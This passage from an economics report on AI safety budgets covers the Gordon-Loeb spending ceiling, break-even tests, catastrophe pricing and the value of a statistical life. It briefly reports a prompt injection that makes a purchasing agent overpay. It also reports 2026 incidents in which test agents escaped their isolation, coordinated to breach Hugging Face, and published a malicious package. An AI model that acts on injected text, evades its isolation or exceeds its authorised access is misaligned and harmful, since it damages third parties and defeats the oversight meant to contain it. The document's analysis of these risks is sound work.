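The ceiling is again 1/e, but the firm should not always spend more on more vulnerable assets. With the same α and tλ, it should spend nothing when the vulnerability is below about 0.1, where the asset is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, where protection is too expensive. Gordon and Loeb's example of a highly vulnerable asset is a firm's plan to sell one of its businesses, when so many people know about the plan that watching them all would cost more than the secrecy is worth. An AI developer would be in a similar position if copies of its model weights were already circulating widely, because securing its own copy better would protect very little.

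### Where the 37% comes from

In the second family, risk falls exponentially as spending rises, because each dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The ceiling is easiest to derive for this family.

Let E be the expected loss with no extra spending, and let k be the rate at which spending cuts the risk. After the firm spends s, the expected loss is E × e^(−ks). The firm wants to minimise the total of that loss and its spending:

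C(s) = E × e^(−ks) + s

The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

kE × e^(−ks) = 1

Now let m = kE, the expected loss times the rate at which spending cuts risk. Then e^(ks) = m, and taking logarithms gives the best budget:

s* = ln(m) / k

Dividing by E gives the budget as a share of the expected loss:

s* / E = ln(m) / m

m is the expected loss, in dollars, that the first dollar of spending prevents. If m is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. As m increases above 1, the share rises to a maximum of 1/e, or 36.8%, at m = e, where its slope, (1 − ln m) / m², is zero. The share falls as m increases further.

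| Loss prevented by the first dollar (m) | Best budget as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0% |
| $1.50 | 27% |
| $2.72 | 37% |
| $10 | 23% |
| $100 | 5% |

The share falls at high values of m because very effective safeguards soon leave little risk to remove. An outsider who knows only that a developer spends 5% of its expected loss on safety therefore cannot tell whether it is spending too little or has excellent safeguards.

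### The best budget in the running example

Each $100 million the hypothetical developer spends on safeguards halves the remaining chance of an accident, so the safeguards follow the exponential pattern. The rate k is ln(2) / 100, or about 0.00693 per million dollars.

With the owner's expected loss at $90 million, m is 0.62, so the first dollar saves the owner only 62 cents. Later dollars save less, so a manager who acts only for the shareholders should spend nothing. The owner's loss in an accident would have to exceed $7.2 billion for the first dollar to pay for itself. The threshold for the whole $100 million package is higher, at $10 billion, because the average dollar in it saves less than the first.

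If we count everyone's expected loss, $390 million, m is 2.70. The best budget is then about $143 million a year, which lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.74%. The remaining expected loss is $144 million, so spending and loss total about $288 million, $102 million less than if the developer spent nothing.

The budget is 36.8% of the expected loss, almost exactly at the ceiling, because the invented figures happen to make m close to e.

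The best budget depends heavily on the estimated chance of an accident. Under this pattern, doubling the expected loss adds $100 million to the best budget, as long as some spending was already worthwhile. The developer should spend $243 million if the true chance is 4%, $43 million if it is 1%, and nothing if it is 0.7%. Leaving the deaths out of the calculation would lower the budget from $143 million to $101 million.

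Some accounts of the 37% result omit the word "expected", which can make the ceiling look far too high. The 2019 survey, for example, at one point describes the ceiling as 37% of "potential losses". The hypothetical developer's accident could cause a loss of $19.5 billion, and 37% of that is $7.2 billion, about 50 times the best budget.

### When the best budget exceeds 37%

The ceiling does not hold for every breach-probability function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, a question they left open. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits the first counterexamples to Hausken (2006), in *Returns to information security investment*, but Hausken's functions depart from the original assumptions. One of them is a logistic curve, in which the first dollars lower the breach probability only slightly and later ones lower it more.

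Willemson looked for a counterexample that stayed closer to the original model. He used

p(s, v) = v × (1 − s/b)^n

for spending below b, the price of removing the risk completely. The highest possible share is ((n − 1)/n)^(n − 1), which approaches 50% as n falls towards 2. This function reaches zero risk, which Gordon and Loeb's assumptions rule out, so Willemson showed that a different curve could replace its last stretch without changing the best budget. If he also dropped a technical condition about the smoothness of the curve, n could fall towards 1 and the share could come as close to 100% as he liked.

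When n is close to 1, the risk falls in almost a straight line as spending rises. Suppose the invented developer could remove all its risk this way for $380 million a year. Every dollar, including the last, would prevent about $1.03 of the $390 million expected loss, so the developer should spend the full $380 million, or 97% of the expected loss.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the ceiling holds for a broad class of functions called log-convex. With these functions, the fraction of the remaining risk that each extra dollar removes never rises. Exponential risk reduction just meets this condition, because the fraction is constant. Linear risk reduction fails it, because the fraction rises as the risk falls. A dollar that cuts the risk from 2% to 1.9% removes a twentieth of what remains, while a dollar that cuts it from 0.2% to 0.1% removes half.

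Lelarge's condition makes sense for independent layers of protection. If one filter stops half of attacks and a second stops half of those that get through, their effects multiply. A straight line is more realistic when a firm fixes a list of equally dangerous faults one by one. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes a real security problem, and the same goes for his own counterexamples. A firm has to find out how its safeguards behave before it can rely on the ceiling.

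An intelligent attacker can also raise the amount worth spending on security. Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attempt constant and acknowledge that they ignore how attackers adapt to better security. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes a related simplification by letting attacks arrive in clusters. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who chooses how much to invest. In that model, it may be rational for the defender to spend up to the full potential loss, because the attacker's spending makes a breach more likely. This matters for AI developers guarding model weights, since a state that wants the weights can spend more when theft looks easy.

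In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the original Gordon-Loeb model to include harm to third parties. Counting that harm raises the ceiling on spending by 37% of its expected value. For the hypothetical developer, the ceiling rises by $110 million, from $33 million to $143 million. The best budget can rise by more than the ceiling does, and in this example it rises from zero to $143 million.

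### Does the limit apply to AI agents?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, book preprint, October 2026) applies the 37% limit to companies that use AI agents. It describes an agent that buys supplies for a manufacturer. A seller's web page contains hidden instructions to ignore a rival's prices, and the agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone reviews them. The safeguards the book covers include human review, circuit breakers that stop an agent automatically, and records that let a company trace what an agent did.

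They advise companies to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on such safeguards, and say a programme that spends more "is over-insuring". Rounding 37% down to a third would cut the invented developer's budget from $143 million to $130 million, at a small net cost of less than $1 million a year.

A bigger risk is that a company will measure the wrong expected harm. The limit is a share of the harm expected without the safeguards, but a company's records usually come from agents that already have some. If the invented developer spent its best budget and then measured the remaining expected loss, it would find $144 million. A third of that is $48 million, so under the rule the developer would appear to be spending three times as much as it should.

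The limit also conflicts with the book's own model of human review. In that model, a company pays people to check some of an agent's actions, and only unchecked actions do harm. Errors spread between unchecked actions, so each unchecked action does more harm when fewer are checked. Suppose a check costs $1. For the agent that the book treats as medium-stakes, the expected harm with no checking is $2 per action. The best policy in the model is to check about 92% of actions, which costs 92 cents per action, or 46% of that expected harm. If the company limited its spending to a third of that expected harm, it would check only two-thirds of the actions, and its total cost per action, including the remaining harm, would rise from 99 cents to $1.07.

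The best budget exceeds 37% in this model because a company can remove all the harm by checking everything, as with Willemson's functions. If errors did not spread, the risk would fall in a straight line, and a company whose agent did slightly more than $1 of harm per action should spend nearly as much on checking as the total expected harm. Darapaneni and colleagues say the book's numbers are illustrative, so they don't establish what companies should spend on review, but they do show that a company can exceed the 37% limit without wasting money.

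Safeguards that work in steps are another exception. Suppose the invented developer's only effective option were a secure data center that cost $250 million a year and cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 0.2%. The data center would be well worth buying because it would prevent $351 million of expected loss, even though its price is 64% of the total expected loss. A developer that capped its budget at a third of the expected loss couldn't buy it and would get no protection.

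Gordon and Loeb warn that their result assumes that spending doesn't come in such lumps. They call this a reasonable first approximation because firms can often spread a purchase over time, dismiss security staff or resell equipment. But a firm that spreads its payments for a building still needs the whole building. Lelarge also assumes in his proof that a firm can buy a fraction of each safeguard.

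Even divisible safeguards can require a fixed outlay first. If the invented developer had to spend $60 million a year on a security team before any other safeguard worked, its best budget would be $203 million, or 52% of the expected loss. It would still be $42 million a year better off than if it spent nothing.

When some of the losses fall on other people, the spending limit depends on whose losses the analyst counts. Darapaneni and colleagues recognise that an agent can harm people who never agreed to its use, and define that harm as a sum over everyone its actions affect. But their budget rule refers only to a sum over the agent's actions. A developer would set its limit at $30 million if it counted only its own losses and at $130 million if it counted everyone's. The law may make the developer pay for part of the difference.

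Gordon and Loeb exclude cases "where a loss could be catastrophic" from their model, because they assume that a firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result. A firm that would pay extra to avoid a ruinous loss should spend more than the amount the model gives. The 37% limit is therefore more useful for an agent that might overpay for supplies than for one that might help someone attack a power grid.

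One safeguard can also protect many firms. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, for example, protects all its customers. Gordon and Loeb did not model a safeguard that protects several assets with related risks.

Suppose ten developers like the invented one shared their safeguards, and each $100 million a year halved the risk for all ten. The best joint budget, counting all ten developers' losses, would be about $476 million. That is 12% of the group's $3.9 billion expected loss, which is within the limit. But it is 122% of any one developer's expected loss, so an analyst who looked at a single firm would reject it.

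Sharing can make safety spending worthwhile even for developers that care only about their own losses. A developer acting alone should spend nothing. But the developers' own expected losses total $900 million, and their best joint budget is $264 million, or about $26 million each. That budget would cut each developer's expected loss from $90 million to about $14 million, leaving it $49 million a year better off after paying its share.

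Each developer would be even better off if the other nine paid and it did not. Lelarge finds the same problem among computer users on a network, where anyone who installs protection also makes infection less likely for everyone else. In his model, users always invest too little from society's point of view, and in some cases a user has less reason to invest as more of the others do. The ten developers would therefore probably need a binding agreement or a regulator to collect the $26 million from each.

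## Estimating the probability and size of AI losses

The hypothetical developer's best budget of $143 million a year depends on two figures assumed without data, a 2% yearly chance of an accident and a $19.5 billion loss if one happens. A real developer would have to estimate both. Engineers have estimated the same quantities for reactors and aircraft for decades, and their methods show what an AI developer lacks.

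### How engineers estimate reactor and aircraft risks

A reactor core usually melts only after several safety systems have failed. Engineers map the possible sequences of events in an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches wherever a safety system works or fails. They take each component's failure rate from tests and maintenance records, then multiply the probabilities along each branch.

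Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once every 20 years. Two diesel generators stand ready to run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, the crew restores power too late one time in five. The yearly chance of a melted core by this route is

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

This assumes that the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the two fail together about one time in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000. The risk of a melted core is then about ten times as high. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima Dai-ichi disabled most of the plant's generators at once.

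Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the first full study of this kind. His *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and the three best-known accidents had melted five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one melted core per 2,900 reactor-years, about seven times Rasmussen's estimate. The comparison is rough because he studied only two American designs, but reactors have at least run long enough to make it possible.

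Airlines have much better accident data. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one per 5.8 million flights. A new aircraft design has no such record. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, which is too long to test, so manufacturers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts.

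The calculation can also go wrong if it rests on a mistaken assumption about how people will behave. Boeing misjudged how pilots of its 737 MAX would respond if a sensor gave a flight-control program a false reading. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In both, the program received false readings and ran as Boeing had designed it.

### What is missing for AI

A pump's failure rate is useful for predicting future failures because next year's pump will be much like this year's. Past failure rates are less useful for AI because developers replace their models within months, and a new model may fail in different ways. The chance of failure also depends on the task and on what the model has access to. An event tree can also omit failures that nobody anticipated, such as an agent finding a password to PocketOS's whole account.

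Copies of a model can fail together, as generators can in a flood. They have identical weights, so an input that causes one copy to make a mistake may well cause another to make it too. A developer who uses one copy to check another's work may therefore be wrong to assume that both will seldom make the same mistake.

Jackson's view that nobody can foresee how failures will combine comes from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, a study of high-risk technologies. If this view is right, no event tree can be complete. One fault may start a fire while another disables the alarm, and adding a second alarm may only create new combinations of failures. Damage spreads furthest in what Perrow called tightly coupled systems, where events move fast and nobody can isolate the failed part. Companies often buy AI agents for their speed, but that speed gives people less time to step in.

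Records of AI accidents are also poor. Public collections such as the OECD AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database rely on crowdsourcing and inconsistent standards, according to the consultancy Oxford Economics. Oxford Economics and the technology company HCLTech are drafting a way to measure the cost of AI incidents. A rise in reports could mean more accidents or just more attention. To turn a count into a rate, an analyst also needs to know how many systems were running without trouble.

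An accident-free record gives little information about the probability of rare accidents. Suppose ten developers like the invented one had each operated for three years without a major accident. The chance of all ten doing so would be 94% if each developer's true yearly chance of an accident were 0.2%, 55% if it were 2%, and 21% if it were 5%. The record is consistent with all three rates, but the best safety budget is zero at 0.2% and about $276 million a year at 5%.

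An analyst can still calculate an expected loss without knowing which figure is right. Someone who considers 0.2% and 5% equally likely can use the average, 2.6%, which gives a best budget of $181 million. The clean record should then lower the average to about 1.1% and the budget to $56 million, because that record was more than four times as likely under the lower figure. But someone who was initially 80% confident in the higher figure would still spend $175 million after seeing the same record. With so little data, the budget depends mostly on what the analyst believed at the start.

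Reactor engineers also have agreed risk thresholds to compare their estimates with. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces these thresholds to the first nuclear risk analyses of the Cold War and notes that governments have agreed on none for AI. A developer that managed to estimate its risk at 2% would therefore have no official standard for judging whether that was too high.

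### Models of AI misuse

Some researchers have built the equivalent of event trees for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers criminals and other attackers who use AI to hack. Its model calculates the expected harm per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack.

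The modellers first estimate the harm from attacks with little or no use of AI, using data about past attacks, case studies and expert review. They divide each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and link the stages in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. One expert checks each baseline model.

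The modellers then estimate "uplift", which is how much AI changes each factor. They choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do and estimate how each indicator affects the four factors. For one scenario, the estimates come from cybersecurity experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The modellers also experiment with using language models as estimators, because there are too few experts to cover every scenario at length. Language models may repeat what they learned from published figures, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence.

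Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected harm. Suppose 100 groups each launch five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $3 million of harm. The expected harm is $30 million a year. If AI brings in 50 more groups, doubles the number of attacks per group and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $135 million a year.

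Errors in the factors also multiply, so the modellers give each factor a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values, which produces a spread of possible harms. Suppose each of the four baseline figures has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the 90% range for the yearly harm is about $3.3 million to $270 million. If one mistaken belief pushes all four estimates in the same direction, the range widens to $370,000 to $2.4 billion.

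The spread also raises the average. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected harm is about $73 million, because the harm can be $240 million above the middle estimate but at most $30 million below it. Multiplying the four middle estimates gives $30 million, less than half of the expected harm.

It is hard to decide how finely to divide a scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends splitting steps until an expert can estimate each one. More steps show more clearly where a safeguard would help, but they take more work to estimate and leave out routes to harm that an expert judging the whole scenario might have allowed for. Experts may also make conflicting assumptions. If one estimates the number of attackers with amateurs in mind and another estimates the success rate with a state's hackers in mind, multiplying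 the two estimates will overstate the number of successful attacks.

The same paper advises leaving out steps that an attacker could skip. Each extra step multiplies the result by a probability below one, so including an optional step with a 50% chance of success would wrongly halve the estimated risk.

### What large AI accidents might cost

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated the size of large losses but not their probability. It reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 of these had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage.

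Eight of the 12 scenarios stop short of human extinction. Two involve damage to critical infrastructure such as power grids, and two involve engineered pandemics. The others are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Losses would range from $30 billion in the least costly scenario to $550 trillion for extinction.

All 12 are far above $1.4 billion, Stix and colleagues' threshold for an event of national importance. They got this figure by adjusting for inflation the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US government assessment set for a cyberattack on data. They conclude that researchers writing about loss of control do not usually mean smaller incidents, such as an agent deleting a database.

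For about half the scenarios, Stix and colleagues matched the outcome to an existing estimate for a similar disaster. For the rest they made rough calculations, often assuming the disaster happened in the United States. Where they had several estimates, they give a 50% confidence interval for the average. The interval measures how much the estimates disagree, so it can be narrow even if they all come from a disaster that is a poor match for the AI scenario. They left out scenarios that were too uncertain to price.

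An analyst can't treat the 12 scenarios as a sample of future accidents. Writers choose scenarios because they're alarming or instructive, so eight examples above $30 billion don't mean that most accidents will be that large. Stix and colleagues also give no probabilities. A $30 billion accident would add $600 million a year to the expected loss at the hypothetical developer's 2% yearly chance, but only $3 million at a yearly chance of one in 10,000.

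Jackson concentrates on the range between small mishaps and catastrophe. His four scenarios for AI's overall effect on the world are a large net benefit, a small net benefit, a small net harm and a large net harm. He assumes large benefits in all four and varies only the damage. In the best case, accidents are mostly small and stay within one firm. In the worst, they spread across firms and countries, so even people who don't use AI keep suffering from other people's accidents.

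He gives no dollar values for the scenarios, but he shows how much a small difference in costs could matter. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $102 billion to accidents. A second country with the same gains and 5% lower losses would come out about $3 billion ahead each year instead of $2 billion behind. When gains and losses are nearly equal, a 5% error in the losses can also change the sign of the estimated net benefit, and the misuse models are uncertain by far more than 5%.

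Jackson also cites a 2024 accident in which a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers and prevented them from restarting, so staff had to repair each one by hand. The estimated cost was more than $5 billion for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide. This ordinary software fault, which involved no attacker, did about as much damage as the hypothetical developer's accident would do to other people and firms.

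### The intrusions of 2026

An incident in July 2026 shows what a detailed AI accident record contains. Between July 11 and 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026).

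METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

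An analyst who had treated the agents' isolation as a reliable barrier in an event tree would now give it a much higher chance of failure. The analyst would also have to redo any estimate that treated the 700 agents as independent risks, because they acted together.

These findings include the number of agents and messages but not the loss in dollars. An estimate of that loss would include the cost of the investigation and repairs at Hugging Face, any business it lost, and any harm to its users. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks, which may have cost more than the attack.

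On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest breach was in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and reports that a third was for internal use. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Here too, the reported figures show how far the intrusion spread but not what it cost.

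Delays in disclosure make it hard to calculate the rate of incidents. Months passed between the first Anthropic breach and its disclosure, so a count made in June would have missed it. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). In OpenAI's case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Attacks on organisations that are slower to notice may never be recorded.

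The analyst also has to decide whether the breaches at the three organisations count as three accidents or one, since badly configured tests led to all of them. Even if three is the right number, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8 accidents over the same period. The number of tests matters too, because three breaches in 1,000 tests would be far more worrying than three in a million.

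### Heavy-tailed losses

Most recorded incidents so far have been small, while the scenarios in the *Playbook* begin at $30 billion. The average loss depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases. Losses are heavy-tailed if rare, extreme cases account for much of the average.

The Pareto distribution is a common model for such losses. It has a minimum loss and an exponent, a, which sets how fast the chance of a larger loss falls. With a minimum of $1 million, the chance that an incident costs more than x million dollars is

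P(loss > x) = x^(−a)

If the exponent a is 1.1, half of all incidents cost less than $1.9 million, but the mean, a / (a − 1) million dollars, is $11 million. About one incident in 2,000 costs more than $1 billion. The part of losses above $1 billion, such as the last $2 billion of a $3 billion loss, makes up 46% of the mean.

A small change in the exponent alters the mean a great deal while hardly affecting a typical incident:

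| Exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Incidents above $1 billion | Share of the mean from the part above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 2% |
| 1.2 | $1.8 million | $6 million | 1 in 4,000 | 21% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 1 in 2,000 | 46% |
| 1.05 | $1.9 million | $21 million | 1 in 1,400 | 67% |

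At an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite.

An analyst with records of 100 incidents would struggle to tell these rows apart. With an exponent of 1.1, there is a 95% chance that none of the 100 cost more than $1 billion, and the largest would typically cost about $90 million. Incidents below $1 billion cost an average of $5.5 million. So even an analyst who made no mistake with the data would usually report about half the true mean or less.

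The choice of safeguard can depend on the missing half of the expected loss, which comes from incidents above $1 billion. Suppose a firm has 20 such incidents a year and can buy a safeguard that prevents half of them for $70 million a year. If the safeguard works equally well on incidents of every size, it saves $110 million a year on average. If it prevents half of the incidents below $1 billion but none of the larger ones, it saves $55 million and isn't worth buying. Tests on everyday mistakes would not show which of these is true.

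Real losses have an upper limit, because people can't lose more than everything they have. A limit of $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, would lower the mean from $11 million to $9.4 million, and a limit of $1 trillion would lower it to $8.5 million. Incidents between those two limits, about one in four million, therefore add almost $1 million to the mean.

Nobody has enough data to say whether AI losses follow a Pareto distribution, and the exponent of 1.1 is only an illustration. One reason to expect a heavy tail is that many firms use the same few models, so one flaw can affect them all, much as a single faulty CrowdStrike update affected many firms at once. Jackson compares AI accidents to fires, which mostly go out when small but occasionally spread.

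### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In the Pareto example, every dollar counts the same. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, showed that catastrophes can be a bigger problem for cost-benefit analysis once we count a dollar as worth more to people who have lost almost everything. He called the result the dismal theorem and published it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

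Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra dollar of consumption in the future. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. The value of the extra dollar is

M = β × C^(−η)

where β reduces the value of later consumption, and η (eta) measures how quickly a dollar matters more as people become poorer. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of it.

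Suppose consumption has a one in 1,000 chance of falling to a tenth, a one in 10,000 chance of falling to a hundredth, and a one in 100,000 chance of falling to a thousandth. Ignoring β, these cases add 0.1, 1 and 10 to the expected value of the extra dollar. Each disaster is a tenth as likely as the one before but adds ten times as much. If the pattern continues, the total has no limit.

Weitzman's theorem explains why the probabilities might fall too slowly. If the logarithm of future consumption followed a bell curve with a known spread, very large drops in consumption would be so unlikely that the expected value of M would be finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data and might underestimate it. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has much thicker tails, and the expected value of M becomes infinite for any finite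 amount of data.

Taken literally, this would mean giving up almost everything today for a little more security later. Weitzman instead put a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation, and proved that the expected value of M grows without limit as that amount grows. Analysts can always get a finite answer by choosing a floor, but the answer then depends mainly on which floor they choose.

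William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only if the probability distribution has a thick enough tail and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition unrealistic because it implies that society would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of losing all consumption. In practice, societies spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids, for example.

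The infinite expected loss in Weitzman's dismal theorem comes from its assumptions, as Nordhaus argued. Even if the expected loss is finite, two analysts who agree about every ordinary accident can reach very different safety budgets because they disagree about the worst one. The theorem also doesn't show how to choose between dangers. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems", pandemics and asteroids among the possible catastrophes besides climate change, and society can't spend almost everything it has on each of them.

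The theorem is also weaker if people can see a disaster developing and stop it, because the worst outcomes then become much less likely. Climate change gives decades of warning, but an accident in a tightly coupled AI system, of the kind Perrow described, might give very little.

### Break-even analysis

Because these probabilities are so uncertain, an analyst may do better to work out how much risk a safeguard must remove to be worth its cost. This is break-even analysis. If a safeguard costs K and an accident would cost L, the safeguard pays for itself when it lowers the probability of the accident by at least

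K / L

A $10 billion programme to prevent a $1 trillion loss breaks even if it cuts the probability of that loss by one percentage point. The analyst then only has to judge whether a cut of that size is plausible, rather than estimate the actual cut.

OMB's Circular A-4 recommends this kind of test when agencies can't put a value on a rule's main benefits. It can produce a clear answer with little data. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied it to the increase in US spending on domestic security after the September 11 attacks. They calculated that the extra money would pay for itself only if it prevented 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010. That threshold is high enough to doubt that the spending met it, even without an exact estimate of the terrorist threat.

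Jackson and his colleague David Frelinger used similar reasoning for AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025). RAND says the report explores the conditions under which the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks would justify the costs.

For the invented developer's first $100 million a year of safeguards, the required cut depends on whose losses the analyst counts:

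| Losses counted | Cost of an accident | Required cut in the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | $4.5 billion | 2.2 percentage points |
| Everyone's, without the deaths | $14.5 billion | 0.7 points |
| Everyone's, with the deaths | $19.5 billion | 0.5 points |

A manager who acts only for the shareholders would need the safeguards to cut the yearly risk by 2.2 percentage points. The whole risk is 2%, so the manager can reject the purchase without knowing how well the safeguards work. A regulator who counts everyone's losses needs them to remove about a quarter of the risk, and could approve them even if they were half as effective as the developer expected.

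The regulator still needs some idea of the starting risk. For the $10 billion programme, a one-point cut could be easy or impossible:

| Chance of the $1 trillion loss without the programme | Share of that risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | More than all of it |
| 1% | All of it |
| 2% | Half |
| 10% | A tenth |

People who disagree about the starting risk will therefore often disagree about the programme, even if they accept the same break-even figure. But they no longer have to agree on exactly how large the risk is. Someone who thinks it is 5% and someone who thinks it is 20% can both support a programme that they expect to remove a quarter of that risk.

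The size of the loss, L, is also a matter of judgment, and a supporter of the programme can make the test easier to pass by choosing a larger one. If L is the *Playbook*'s $550 trillion for extinction, the same $10 billion would need to cut the probability by only one in 55,000. Almost nobody can say with confidence that a programme does less than that, so the test stops separating good programmes from bad ones. It is most informative when analysts can describe L in detail and the required cut is large enough for experts to have a view on it.

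The probability has to cover the same period as the programme. If the $10 billion buys ten years of protection, the required cut is about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.12 with a discount rate of 3%. Comparing the full percentage point with the risk in a single year would make the required cut about nine times too high. If a safeguard reduces the risk of several kinds of accident, the cut required in each is smaller still. For example, a safeguard that makes both theft and misuse less likely can pay for itself even if neither benefit would be enough alone.

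As with the Hand formula, a whole programme can pass the test even if parts of it are not worth their cost. An analyst should therefore test each part separately where possible, and compare it with other uses of the same money.

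## The value of a statistical life

So far, the running example has counted each of its 500 deaths as $10 million. That figure is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists work out from how people treat small changes in their own risk of dying.

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds one in 10,000 to their yearly risk of death. On average, the extra risk kills one of them a year, and together they receive $10 million for bearing it. The VSL is the payment divided by the risk:

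VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. The NRC's guidance on pricing radiation quotes an example from OMB's Circular A-4, in which a rule saves two "statistical lives" a year by cutting the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of two million people. Nobody can tell which two people the rule saved. Similarly, no worker in the first example agreed to die for $10 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once recommended the name "value of risk reduction" because people so often misunderstand "value of a statistical life", but the latter is still the usual term.

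### Wages and surveys

Most American estimates come from wages. If roofers earn $1,500 a year more than otherwise similar painters, and their yearly risk of death is 1.5 in 10,000 higher, the VSL is again $10 million.

Workers who are otherwise similar are hard to find. Roofing is also hot and uncomfortable, and if $500 of the extra pay is for the heat, the VSL falls to $6.7 million. People who stay calm in danger may be more productive, so what looks like pay for risk can be pay for skill. Official counts of deaths at work are incomplete. The NRC describes all three problems but notes that many researchers still consider wage studies the most promising source.

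Wage studies also assume that workers know the risks and could have taken a safer job. If roofers underestimate the danger or have no other offers, their pay is a poor measure of how much they value safety. And people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than other people do, in which case their wages understate what the public would pay for safety.

Some researchers instead estimate the VSL from what people buy. Someone who pays $50 for a smoke alarm that cuts the risk of death by one in 100,000 has a VSL of at least $5 million. It could be higher, because the buyer might have been willing to pay more. This is one reason estimates from purchases tend to be a little lower than those from wages.

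In surveys, researchers ask people directly how much they would pay for a stated cut in risk. The questions can cover any danger, including one that no market puts a price on, such as an AI accident. But respondents don't have to pay the sum they name, and most people find very small probabilities hard to think about. Suppose people offer $50 for a cut of one in 100,000 and also $50 for a cut twice as large. The VSL is then $5 million based on the smaller cut and $2.5 million based on the larger one.

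Agencies try to reduce these errors by combining many studies. The EPA based its figure on 26 studies, 21 of which used wages and five surveys. The NRC set its 2014 figure of $9.0 million by averaging those of the EPA and the US Department of Transportation (DOT), so agreement between agencies is weak evidence that they have the right number.

### The human-capital method

An older approach, the human-capital method, values a person by the future earnings lost if they die. A worker who earns $60,000 a year and has 30 years left to work is worth about $1.2 million at a discount rate of 3%, or $745,000 at 7%.

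Valuing a life by lost earnings treats it much as replacement cost treats a machine. The analyst counts what the person would have produced and ignores what being alive is worth to them. A retired person with no earnings therefore counts for nothing, and a low-paid worker counts for less than a well-paid one.

The lost-earnings method measures the output that an economy loses when a worker dies. But people want to stay alive for more than their wages, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is usually several times larger. An analyst who uses a VSL shouldn't add lost earnings to it, because people who pay to stay alive are already paying partly to keep their income.

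### What agencies use now

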